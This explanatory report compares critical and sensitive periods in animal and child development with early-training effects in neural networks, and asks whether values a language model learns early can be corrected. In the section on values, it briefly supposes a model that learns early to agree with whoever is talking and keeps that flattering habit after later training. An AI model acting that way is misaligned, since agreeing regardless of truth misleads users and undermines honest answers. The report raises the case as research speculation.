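# Critical learning periods in neural networks and sensitive periods in human development: can values learned early be corrected?

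## Sensitive periods in development and stages of training in networks

A critical period is a limited time in which missing or distorted experience causes impairment that later experience does not repair. The standard example is eyesight in young mammals, and biologists have described similar periods for birdsong and for the bond between a chick and its parent. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, can show a comparable effect. Some networks that begin training on blurred images stay worse at recognising sharp ones, even after long training on sharp images. Some children who spent their first years in Romanian orphanages still had social difficulties as adults.

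Findings like these raise the question of whether anyone can later correct bad values that a child or a language model learned early. Nearly all the classic evidence is about abilities such as sight, and about experience that was missing. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether it also applies to values, and to teaching that was wrong rather than absent.

### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s the neurobiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied how much the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, depends on experience. They sewed one eyelid of young kittens shut and left the other eye open for comparison. In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) reported that kittens treated this way for their first three months were blind in the deprived eye. The cause appeared to be in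 the cortex, where most cells responded only to the other eye. A later review, *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, reports that over 98 percent of recorded cells did not respond to the deprived eye. Adult cats showed no such change. According to *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, a review of research on "lazy eye", a kitten's susceptibility starts near the beginning of the fourth week of life, stays high between the sixth and eighth weeks and is gone after the third month.

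Closing both eyes did less damage than closing one, leaving more than half the cells responsive to both eyes. The damage from closing one eye therefore came mainly from the open eye taking over cells that would normally have responded to the closed eye, rather than from disuse.

The group then moved to monkeys and varied the age and length of the closure. Each row below describes one animal from Wiesel's lecture.

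| Age at closure | Length of closure | Cortical cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 12 days | Large shift to the open eye, much as after months of closure |
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Great majority driven only by the open eye |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong shift, but weaker than after earlier closures |
| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate shift |
| 6 years (adult) | 1½ years | No obvious shift |

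They also tried to undo the damage by opening the closed eye and closing the good one. When they did this at three or six weeks of age, the eye they had closed first regained nearly all the cells. At one year the switch had no effect, even though the good eye then stayed shut for two and a half years. Age alone does not explain the failure, because closing one eye of a normal monkey at one year still changed its cortex. Wiesel thought connections are harder to repair once they have changed. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison rests on one illustrated monkey at each age, and the oldest had also gone without the first eye for far longer than the others.

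### Critical and sensitive periods

In *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, Knudsen (2004) supplied definitions that child development researchers have since borrowed. A sensitive period is a limited time in which experience has an unusually strong effect on the brain. A critical period is a sensitive period in which the experience is essential for normal development and permanently affects performance. For simplicity, this report uses "sensitive period" only for windows after which change remains possible.

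Knudsen uses barn owls as an example of a sensitive period that is not critical. A young owl's brain learns to match sounds to places. If researchers alter the bird's hearing or vision during this time, it forms a skewed map of where sounds come from. Adult owls can regain a normal map once their senses are back to normal, but only if they live in rich surroundings rather than alone in a cage. Knudsen pictures this as a ball in a landscape. Early experience digs a valley, which the ball can later leave only with an extra push from attention, arousal or reward. After a critical period, the other valleys have vanished, or no available push is large enough to move the ball into them.

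The owls' sensitive period would have looked like a critical one if nobody had moved them out of their cages. A strong early effect is therefore not enough to establish a critical period; serious attempts at repair must also have failed. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, go further and argue that a critical period is defined only by the window's closure and the permanence that results. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, a review of research on neglected and institutionalised children, keep the popular term "critical period" but concede that nearly all the periods they describe are probably sensitive ones.

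Knudsen adds that these periods belong to particular brain circuits and can be hard to detect from behaviour. One of Wiesel's monkeys had an eye closed for nine days, from day 21 to day 30, and then lived for four years with both eyes open. At first it seemed blind in that eye, but it slowly regained the use of it, reaching an acuity between 20/80 and 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the other eye. Yet most of the cells in its cortex still did not respond to the eye that had been shut, so judging by behaviour alone would have underestimated the remaining damage.

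### Timing, duration, amount and what came after

An early experience may have left a mark on an adult because of the age at which it happened, because it went on for a long time, because the total amount was large, or because little happened afterwards to counteract it. Duration and total amount can differ, since a short experience can be intense and a long one mild. Only the first explanation, age, describes a critical or sensitive period.

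For the monkeys, timing is fairly clearly the best explanation. Twelve days of eye closure in infancy had an effect that eighteen months did not have in an adult, so neither duration nor amount can fully explain the damage. Four years of normal sight did not restore the cortex of the monkey with the nine-day closure, so a shortage of later experience does not fully explain it either.

*The relationship between type, timing and duration of exposure* (Farooq, Russell and colleagues, 2024) used data on over 22,000 British children to examine which childhood adversities are associated with self-harm and depression in adolescence. In two of its three cohorts, the study could compare a model in which only one age band matters (0–5, 6–10 or 11–13 years) with a model in which risk increases each time the same adversity recurs. The second model fitted well for parents' mental health problems, where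 each further occasion was associated with about 18 percent higher odds of self-harm and depression together in both cohorts. For other adversities, middle childhood mattered most in one cohort, and early childhood and adolescence in the other, so the results give little support for any single sensitive period.

A link between the amount of abuse and later harm can also hide an effect of timing. In *Childhood Maltreatment, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation*, Khan, McCormack and colleagues (2015) point out that if abuse did harm only at one particular age, children with longer or more varied abuse would still fare worse on average, because they would be more likely to have been abused at that age. Exposure in neighbouring years is also strongly correlated, so the effects of each year are hard to separate. In their sample of 560 young adults, emotional abuse at age 14 predicted depression better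 than the number of types of maltreatment did. But the study was observational, and participants reported the ages from memory.

A design that could separate the four explanations would assign learners at random and change one thing at a time:

- the same experience, at the same length and intensity, starting at different ages
- the same total amount, spread over a short or a long stretch
- different amounts over the same stretch
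- different amounts of opposing experience afterwards, with everything before it held equal

An experiment that varies when learners have an experience would also need learners who never have it. If everyone takes the final test at the same age, those exposed early have had more time to recover, so the experimenter also has to equalise the time since exposure. Nobody could run such an experiment on children's values, but running it on networks depends mostly on the computing budget.

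### How a network learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with random weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula called the loss measures how wrong it was, and calculus supplies the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a little in the opposite direction:

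θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇J(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights, J for the loss, ∇J for its gradient and η for the learning rate. If the learning rate is a tenth as large, the same gradient moves the weights a tenth as far.

Engineers usually change the learning rate during training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes a common pattern of a short warm-up, a long period at a high rate, and then a decay. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists many such schedules, including one for a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose rate fell tenfold, from 0.00032 to 0.000032. A falling rate could by itself mimic the closing of a sensitive period, because later data would change the weights less. However, engineers can raise a network's rate again, which they cannot do with a brain. This step is called a learning-rate restart.

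Language models go through three stages of training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of general text. Midtraining is shorter and uses more carefully selected text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example answers and methods that reward preferred or successful behaviour. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes training its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining, followed by reinforcement learning in five domains and a final round of fine-tuning.

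Its learning rate stayed constant after warm-up throughout each phase of pretraining, instead of declining steadily as in older schedules. In midtraining, the rate rose to the same peak again, fell to 10 percent of that peak and stayed there. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar plan, with a constant rate until the last part of midtraining and then a fall to zero. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives one reason to delay the decay, reporting that models that skipped it did better after fine-tuning. In models trained this way, the learning rate is no higher for the first trillion tokens of pretraining than for the last trillion.

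They may even be at a disadvantage, because *K2-Horizon*'s recipe also includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights very slightly at every step. With its published settings (a learning rate of 0.00014, a decay coefficient of 0.073 and 450,000 steps), decay alone would leave only about 1 percent of a weight's starting value by the end of pretraining. If a lesson from the first days of training is still visible at the end, later training must have renewed it or built on it.

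Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, ran an experiment close to the design above. They trained small models on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, with some computer code mixed in. They separately varied when the code began (after 12 to 105 billion tokens) and its share of the mixture (10 to 80 percent), then fine-tuned the models on Python. A mixture of 80 percent code worked best when it began early, but did clearly worse than 10 percent when it began at 105 billion tokens. A larger share of code did not make up for a late start. A mixture of 30 percent from 84 billion tokens did worse than 10 percent from 42 billion, even though, if both ran to the end, the model that started later saw about 50 percent more code.

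Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had lost plasticity, the ability to change in response to new data. But the learning rate also fell throughout training, so the updates were smaller when code was introduced late. The falling learning rate would explain why late code helped less, but it does not obviously explain why a large amount of late code did worse than a small amount. Their explanation therefore remains possible, at least for coding ability.

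### Values, and what would count as correcting them

A person's values are lasting priorities and moral attitudes, such as how much honesty weighs against loyalty, or whom one owes help. A language model's values have to be defined more narrowly, as stable tendencies to prefer some actions or stances over others, which researchers infer from its behaviour. This definition requires stability but leaves open whether anything like conviction underlies these tendencies. If a model flatters the user under one wording of a question but not under another, those responses do not show a stable preference and so do not count as evidence of a value.

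A kitten with a closed eye fails to gain an ability, whereas a child whose family teaches contempt for some group of people has learned successfully, but learned the wrong thing. Knudsen's review gives a reason to expect these two faults to behave differently. Young songbirds that hear no song can learn their species' song until much later than birds that hear and memorise an abnormal one, because lack of input extends the sensitive period and wrong input helps to end it. The extension is limited, and birds that hear nothing throughout the period sing abnormally for life. Even so, a result about neglected children does not automatically apply to badly taught children, or to a model trained on the wrong text.

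"Corrected" is ambiguous too. It can mean any of three things:

1. The learner now behaves like one that never had the bad experience.
2. The change lasts through further training, or carries over to a new setting.
3. No trace remains that would speed relearning. Psychologists call such faster relearning "savings".

The monkey whose eye was closed for nine days recovered substantially but still did not match a normal animal. Even an animal that behaves normally can retain what it learned early. Knudsen's owls that had learned an unusual sound map when young could use it again as adults. The clearest example of savings, or faster relearning, comes from mice. *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* recounts that one eye must normally be closed for at least five days to shift an adult mouse's cortical responses toward the open eye, but a shorter closure is enough if the mouse has had one before.

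Early experience can leave traces other than savings, the faster relearning of something learned before. *Early monocular deprivation reduces the capacity for neural plasticity* reports that in cats, a brief early closure of one eye made the visual system less responsive to a later closure of the other. A test that looked only for savings would have missed this effect.

The savings test is nearly unusable for human values, because researchers may not teach a reformed adult to hate again just to measure how quickly they relearn it. The test is routine for language models. Researchers can copy a model's weights, retrain the copy on the bad material, and compare the number of training steps it needs with the number needed by a model that never saw that material.

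## Early deficits that later training does not repair

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) appear to have been the first to report a critical period in an artificial network, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. They based their experiment on childhood cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye and can leave a person with poor sight if surgeons remove them too late. They trained a network on blurred pictures at first, switched to sharp ones, and then measured how well it recognised objects.

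### Blurred images

Achille and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats and trucks. They shrank each photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained networks on these blurred images for varying numbers of epochs (passes through all the training images), then on the sharp originals for another 160. Every network therefore had the same amount of training on sharp images, however long the blur had lasted.

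Blurring the training images for a short time did little harm. When the blur lasted more than roughly 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error rate was much higher, at worst about three times that of a network that saw only sharp images.

A blur that ends later has also lasted longer, so this experiment cannot separate timing from duration. To separate them, Achille and colleagues applied a 40-epoch blur at different points in training. It did the most damage when it came at around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when the network normally improves fastest. After accuracy had levelled off, the same blur had little or no effect.

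Shifting the blur to different epochs keeps its duration fixed, but the learning rate also changed, starting at 0.05 and falling by 3 percent every epoch. When sharp images returned, the rate was about 0.015 for a network whose blur ended at epoch 40 and about 0.006 for one whose blur ended at epoch 70. Part of what looks like a sensitive age could therefore be the result of too few large weight updates after the blur ended.

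The effect is fairly robust. Achille and colleagues found it in a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network), in a simpler network that read handwritten digits, and with a different training algorithm. It grew with the number of layers, and *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same trend in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. A replication on the forum LessWrong, *epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, moved the end of the window by changing the batch size, the number of images behind each training step. The decline levelled off between epochs 80 and 100 with 128 images per step, and between epochs 120 and 160 with 64. The post attributes this to the noisier steps that smaller batches produce, which help the network escape a poor solution. But halving the batch also doubles the number of steps per epoch, so those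 networks had more opportunity to recover.

### Upside-down images, swapped labels and noise

Some early deficits had no lasting effect. Achille and colleagues trained some networks on upside-down images and others on images with shuffled class names, so that every cat might be labeled "truck". Both groups quickly reached normal accuracy once the researchers corrected the images or labels.

Achille and colleagues call upside-down images and wrong labels high-level deficits. Both leave the edges and textures in the images intact, so the network can keep most of the pattern detectors it has built and change how it combines or names them. Blur is a low-level deficit because it removes the fine patterns. The first layer of a network trained on blurred images contained only detectors for smooth, coarse patterns, and if sharp images came too late, it never developed detectors for fine ones.

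The result for white noise was more surprising, because it did less lasting harm than blur even though it contains no information about cats or trucks. The researchers replaced every picture with a fixed pattern of random dots, and the network had to memorise the label for each pattern. The network can learn a crude but working classifier from blurred pictures, but not from noise, and that classifier ignores fine detail. Similarly, songbirds that hear no song stay able to learn for longer than those that memorise an abnormal one, as described in the previous section.

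Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) tested this idea more directly in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks for 700 epochs on versions of CIFAR-10 with some labels wrong or some images missing, and then for 800 epochs on the correct data. They varied how much of the early data was sound, which changed how useful the early features were (a feature is an aspect of the image that the network has learned to pick out). To measure usefulness, they froze the features after the first stage and trained only a new final layer on correct data. Features that supported about 30 percent accuracy in this test hardly affected the network's final performance, but features that supported about 60 percent lowered it markedly. Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features, which they call "legacy features", when they are good enough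 to be relevant, even if better ones are available to learn.

In another experiment, Igl and colleagues gave each image its own random wrong label, corrected the labels gradually over 1,000 epochs, and then trained the network for 1,500 more on clean data. Accuracy on the training images ended up almost normal, but accuracy on new images did not, so checking only the training images would have missed the lasting damage. The result differs from the one with shuffled class names, probably because those wrong labels were consistent. When every cat is labelled "truck", the network still learns what cats have in common. With random labels, cats no longer shared a label, and the network had to memorise pictures individually.

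### Fisher information and the closing of the window

To explain why the window closes, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's predictions depend on its weights. Suppose someone nudges the weights θ by a small amount δ. Up to a constant factor, the predictions then change by about δ·Fδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[ ∇ log p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network assigns to label y for image x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. E is an average over the training images, with labels sampled from the network's own predictions. Changing a weight with little Fisher information has little effect on the output.

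The matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute. Achille and colleagues used its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal:

tr(F) = E[ ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖² ]

This is the average squared length of the gradient. It is large when small changes to the weights would alter the predictions a lot.

In normal training the trace rose steeply while the network was learning fast, then fell while accuracy was still improving slowly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as the removal of redundant connections, and they compare this to a young brain growing too many synapses and then pruning them. They infer that the network loses "information plasticity", the ability to change how information is distributed across its layers. In a network trained only on sharp images, the middle layers held most of the information. Blurring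 the images until epoch 100 shifted information toward the top layers, where it stayed after the blur ended. When the blur ended sooner, some of it shifted back.

The trace of the Fisher information and the sensitivity to blur rise and fall at about the same time, but this is only a correlation. The researchers did not change the Fisher information to see whether sensitivity changed too. They matched the two curves using a formula with three adjustable constants, so two curves that peaked at roughly the same epochs would probably have fitted well whatever the cause.

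*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019), a later paper from the same group, makes the trace look even less like a cause. It treated a lack of regularization as a kind of deficit. Regularization covers methods, such as weight decay, that discourage a network from memorising its training data. A ResNet-18 trained with weight decay for all 200 epochs had about 5 percent error on CIFAR-10. Stopping weight decay after the first 100 epochs gave an equally good result. Starting it 50 epochs late gave about 7 percent error, as bad as using no weight decay at all. When weight decay was applied for only 50 epochs, it raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points if it started at the beginning, 1.39 points if it started at epoch 25, and only 0.24 points if it started at epoch 50.

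In these experiments, networks whose trace peaked higher did better, with a correlation of 0.92 between the peak and final accuracy, but in the blur experiments the damaged networks had the higher trace. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this reversal and suggest that too high or too low a trace may be harmful. The window also depends on what is missing, since it was much less distinct for random crops and mirror images, another form of regularization, than for weight decay. Engineers can still use such windows. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to find the epoch after which a training run can drop its more compute-intensive methods.

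### Raising the learning rate again

The damage may not be permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a ResNet-18 and found the same decline, with accuracies about one point lower than in the original. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the sharp images arrived almost eliminated the decline. Larger restart values brought more recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 blurred epochs made the result worse, but that was a steep cut from the ordinary schedule, in which the rates at those points would have been about 0.054 and 0.030.

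Achille and colleagues tested whether the falling learning rate caused the critical period by repeating their experiment with a constant rate. They still found a critical period, though a slower one, and concluded that the falling rate could not explain it. Their choice of constant rate may explain why Pawlak's result seems to contradict this. The rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, and the falling schedule would not have reached it until about epoch 128. The network was therefore still taking small steps when it needed to recover. Both findings make sense if the size of the later steps matters, rather than whether earlier steps were larger.

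That reading is plausible but unproven. The obvious test is to train with and without the blur while holding the learning rate at 0.05 or 0.1 throughout, but neither paper reports it. Even that test would be imperfect, because a network that keeps taking large steps never settles into a precise solution. There is also some evidence against the reading. Weight decay keeps weights small, so the same step changes them by a larger proportion, which in effect raises the learning rate. Golatkar and colleagues found that networks given weight decay from epoch 50 still did poorly despite this higher effective rate, although a modest increase late in training may be too little to help.

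If restarting the learning rate schedule repairs nearly all the damage, the period when blurred images cause it is better described as sensitive than critical. The falling learning rate had hidden the network's ability to recover, much as living in a cage hid the same ability in Knudsen's owls.

Restarts may work less well when the deficit affects only some classes. Pawlak also corrupted only the images of certain classes. With five classes corrupted, the trained network often confused them with the five clean ones, in both directions, but did not confuse the clean classes with each other. Pawlak concludes that such deficits are harder to detect and respond less to restarts. The paper clearly shows the confusion but gives no accuracy figures for restarts in this setting, so the claim about restarts is less well supported.

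Pawlak's comparison of kinds of corruption also fits the idea of legacy features. Changes in brightness or colour left no measurable gap. Added noise did more harm than blur or pixelation at moderate settings, but the least harm of the three at extreme settings. Moderate noise leaves enough of the picture for the network to learn half-useful features, while extreme noise leaves very little to learn from.

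Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that early blur is harmful in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*. To imitate the blurry vision of human babies, they blurred images for the first fifth of training, removed the blur in stages, and kept mixing in some blurred images afterwards. A ResNet-18's error on clean images rose from 5.24 to 6.92 percent, but its error on images with fog, noise and other distortions fell from 25.03 to 18.78 percent, which is a good trade for many purposes.

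However, most of the benefit seems to come from training on blurred images at some point, with their order mattering little. In a separate comparison, the blur-first method had 6.63 percent error on clean images and 17.58 percent on distorted ones, while blurring a fifth of the images throughout training gave 6.18 and 18.02 percent. Blurring first therefore lowered error on distorted images by less than half a point and raised error on clean images by about the same amount.

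### Starting with half the data

Early training can reduce a network's final accuracy even when nothing is wrong with the early data. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on a random half of a dataset and then on all of it. This is called warm-starting, and companies would like to use it to update a model with new data instead of retraining it from scratch. The table compares warm-started networks with ones that began from random weights and trained on all the data from the start. Each figure is the percentage of unseen images that the network classified correctly.

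| Dataset and type of model | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet-18 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN), three-layer network | 76.7 | 69.4 |

Training first on half the dataset barely hurt logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and a loss with a single valley, so its starting point should hardly matter. It did hurt most of the deeper networks, and a few epochs were enough to cause damage. Ash and Adams point out the link to early training on blurred images, but here the harm occurred even though the early images were the same kind as the later ones. In Pawlak's version, starting with only 1,000 images (2 percent of the data) hurt more than starting with the full set extremely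 corrupted. Restarting at the original learning rate completely closed the gap caused by the small starting set.

Other researchers have also found that larger steps help. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, substantially reduced the gap with a tenfold larger learning rate in the second stage. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, closed it by raising the rate again while keeping the weights from growing. Berariu and colleagues suggest that training begins with an exploratory phase, in which large, noisy steps move the network between regions until it reaches a valley wide enough to hold it, and that it then only refines its position. An already trained network has learned to ignore many irrelevant details, so its steps are less noisy and it explores less when the new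 data arrive.

Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some warm-started networks matched the ones that began from random weights. But they took about as long to train as those did, and their final weights had little resemblance to their weights at the start of the second stage. Ash and Adams conclude that these networks had apparently forgotten the first stage. A high learning rate may therefore repair early damage by erasing much of what the network learned early, both good and bad.

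They also found a gentler remedy, which they call "shrink and perturb". Before the new data arrive, it multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

θ(new) = λ θ(old) + noise

Shrinking all the weights makes the network less confident but mostly preserves which answer it ranks highest. The network then learns more evenly from old and new images, instead of mainly from the new ones it gets wrong. In an experiment that added 1,000 images at a time, shrinking the weights to 60% of their values (λ = 0.6) matched the accuracy of training from scratch in much less time. A network can therefore sometimes recover without losing everything it had learned.

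### Are values more like blur or like upside-down images?

Applied to values, these experiments predict different outcomes for different kinds of fault. A language model trained on a lot of text praising cruelty has probably learned what cruelty is, who suffers from it and how people describe it, but has the wrong attitude toward it. This resembles a network that calls every cat a truck, and later training should correct it fairly easily. The same applies to a child who learns contempt for a group of people but understands what kindness is, at least toward everyone else.

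A network trained on blurred images would correspond to a learner that lacks the distinctions its values depend on. If a model's early data didn't distinguish lies from honest mistakes, later training on honesty would have little to build on. Such a gap seems unlikely in a large language model because general internet text is so varied, though heavily filtered data might produce one. In human development, this case may be closer to neglect than to bad teaching.

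Igl and colleagues' results suggest that a roughly right value could be harder to correct than a plainly wrong one. Suppose a model learns early to agree with whoever is talking to it. People are often right, so agreement often produces a good answer, and later training might correct the exceptions without replacing the habit. Contempt for a single group could persist because, like Pawlak's corrupted classes, it might hardly show in an average score. The restart that removes a general fault might also remove less of it.

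The same corrective text should have more effect at a high learning rate than at a low one, a prediction researchers can test directly. If it holds, midtraining that returns the rate to its peak, as in the K2-Horizon models, would be a better time to correct a value than a final round of training at a low rate. But a high rate could also erase good values learned early, so a test would have to measure those too.

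All of this extrapolates from image classifiers trained dozens or hundreds of times on the same 50,000 or fewer pictures, whereas a language model sees most of its text only a few times. Recovery in these experiments meant normal accuracy on new images. Achille and colleagues did not test whether a network that had recovered from upside-down images would relearn them faster than one that had never seen any. So even if bad values are like upside-down images, we can predict only that behaviour will recover, and a model could behave well and still relearn the old value unusually quickly.

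## Whether learning alone can fix early experience in place

A child's brain changes with age whatever the child is learning, and many researchers attribute critical periods to those changes. A neural network doesn't age. Its weights change only through training, and its learning rate falls only if an engineer lowers it. If aging fully explains critical periods, a language model's early lessons should be no harder to correct than later ones. They might be harder to correct if learning alone can have the same effect as aging.

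*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) sets out two strong claims that experiments on networks could refute. The first is that critical periods require built-in changes in the learner. The second is that every successful learner develops critical periods simply by learning. Researchers now have fairly good counterexamples to both: networks that have a critical period without built-in changes, and successful networks that have no critical period. Learning alone can make early experience last, but only under some conditions.

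### Two pathways learning one task

In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto looked for a very simple network that would still have a critical period. Each layer of their network only multiplies and adds, without the non-linear step that ordinary networks have between layers. A stack of such layers cannot compute anything that a single layer couldn't, but it learns differently because the change in each layer's weights depends on the weights in all the others.

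The network has two separate pathways that receive the same input, a bit like two eyes looking at one scene, and it adds their outputs. The task consists of several independent patterns, each with a strength S that the network has to reach. If the two pathways contribute strengths a and b to a pattern, training shrinks the error S − a − b to zero. Any split that adds up to S is equally good.

A simplified example shows what depth does. Suppose a pathway has L layers, and every layer multiplies its input by the same weight w. The pathway's strength is then w to the power L, and gradient descent changes the weight in proportion to

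(S − a − b) × L × w^(L−1)

If early neglect has left the pathway at w = 0.1, the factor L × w^(L−1) is 1 for one layer, 0.2 for two layers and 0.004 for four. With the same error, the weight changes 250 times more slowly in the four-layer pathway than in the one-layer pathway.

The example differs from the paper in two ways that affect the numbers. It uses the same weight in every layer, while in the paper each layer has its own weights. It also starts deep pathways off weaker, since w = 0.1 gives a strength of 0.1 with one layer but only 0.0001 with four. In the paper's main simulations, the starting weights were set so that a pathway's overall strength did not depend on its depth. The table below corrects both differences. It starts the neglected pathway at strength 0.01 whatever its depth and the other pathway at 0.02, and sets S to 1.

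| Layers in each pathway | Growth of the neglected pathway at the start, per unit of error | Final share of the work (other pathway / neglected pathway) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50.5% / 49.5% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 67% / 33% |
| 4 | 0.004 | 94% / 6% |

These figures assume that all layers of a pathway have equal weights, whereas the paper's equations track the last layer separately. But the figures show how a small head start leads to near-total dominance as depth increases.

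Competition between the pathways makes the difference permanent. Both learn from the same error, so once the stronger one has brought that error to zero, the weaker one stops learning. Slow growth alone would not have this effect, because a slow pathway could catch up if training went on long enough.

Kleinman and colleagues tested the effect of timing by blocking all learning in one of two four-layer pathways for 150 epochs. When the block began at the start of training, the other pathway took over every pattern. When it began at epoch 400, the other pathway took over only the weaker patterns, which the network had not yet learned. A block at epoch 750 had no visible effect. This is cleaner evidence for the effect of timing than the blurred-image experiments gave, because the length of the deficit and the learning rate were both fixed. The window also closed separately for each pattern,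 at about the time the network learned it.

The blocked pathway could still learn. In another simulation, Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed one pattern from the other. The blocked pathway later learned only that pattern. They modelled this on a 1972 experiment in which Guillery closed one of an animal's eyes and damaged a small area of the open one. The closed eye took over only the part of vision that the damaged area would have served. Competition between pathways also fits Wiesel's finding that closing both of a kitten's eyes did less damage than closing one.

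However, the network's overall output was the same with or without the early block. The deficit changed which pathway produced that output, and the harm would show only if the network later had to rely on the neglected pathway alone, as when an experimenter covers a kitten's good eye. According to the linear-network paper, an earlier study by the same three researchers found that early deficits in networks that combine two senses changed the networks' behaviour as well as their internal representations.

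### When later data leave the answer open

To see whether early training could also harm performance, Kleinman and colleagues gave linear networks a different task, filling in the missing entries of a table. Streaming services do this when they predict how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. The task is solvable because a few underlying patterns generate the whole table. The number of those patterns is the table's rank.

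The researchers first trained networks on a table of rank 10, then switched to a table of rank 5 with 2,000 of its 10,000 entries visible. Networks with two or three layers filled in the missing entries less accurately if they had trained for long on the first table. Single-layer networks did not get worse, but only because they can't fill in missing entries at all. Starting with a simpler table, of rank 2, did no harm.

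The early training left no measurable damage when 3,000 or 4,000 entries of the second table were visible. When few entries are visible, many tables fit the data and the weights left over from the first task influence which one the network learns, but with enough entries only the right table fits. So whether the effects of early training last depends partly on how many alternatives the later data rule out. But because the first task always started at the beginning of training and only its length varied, this part of the paper is evidence about the duration of early training, not about a sensitive age.

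### A forgotten language in speech models

Children adopted from abroad often lose their first language completely and learn the new one about as well as their classmates. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) imitated this with speech recognition models in *Lost but not erased*. In one version, they trained a model to transcribe German for 8,400 updates, until its word error rate fell to about 14 percent, and then switched it abruptly to French. They also ran other pairings of German, French and English.

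The learning rate rose during a warm-up and then stayed constant, without the late drop that is standard for such models. The warm-up lasted 12,000 updates, longer than the whole German phase, so the model learned in smaller steps during that phase than it did later with French. A falling learning rate therefore can't explain why some of the German remained.

By ordinary measures, the model retained no German after its training switched to French. To track the loss, Plantinga and colleagues connected the part of the model that processes sound to the output part of a model that still knew German. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German sentence had fallen to 25.9 percent, compared with 25.4 percent when the audio was scrambled. In French, the switched model reached 93.6 percent, and a model trained only on French reached 93.7 percent.

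When the researchers then trained both models on German, the switched model reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model, a clear case of savings. Training on any second language might have helped, so they also tested a model that had switched from English to French. The model with early German needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than this one, so most of the savings came from German in particular.

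Plantinga and colleagues looked for the location of the trace by comparing how different models organised the same 500 German recordings. In the lowest four of the twelve sound-processing layers, the model that had switched from German still resembled a German model more than a French-only model did. The other eight layers had almost no trace. This measurement is not decisive, because the model that had switched from English showed much of the same resemblance (6.3 percent, against 8.3 percent for the one with early German), and the margins of error overlapped. They also tested the location more directly by swapping layers between the model with early German and the French-only one. The relearning advantage shrank most when they swapped the lowest layers.

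Averaged over four of the language pairings, the trace was largest after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and then slowly declined, so more early German did not mean a stronger trace. One pairing, English to French, did not follow this pattern.

Plantinga and colleagues argue that the lowest layers became entrenched because the higher layers depend on them, so any change at the bottom would disrupt everything above it. That is plausible, but the lowest layers may instead detect features of sound that German and French share, in which case training on French would have changed them little. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Switching to a language that needs quite different sound features, such as one with tones, would be a better test.

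The paper describes its results as critical-period effects. They don't fit the definition used here, because the model learned French fully and the trace of German made relearning easier. The experiment shows that a learner with no biological maturation can retain a trace of early experience without lasting impairment.

### Adoptees who lost their first language

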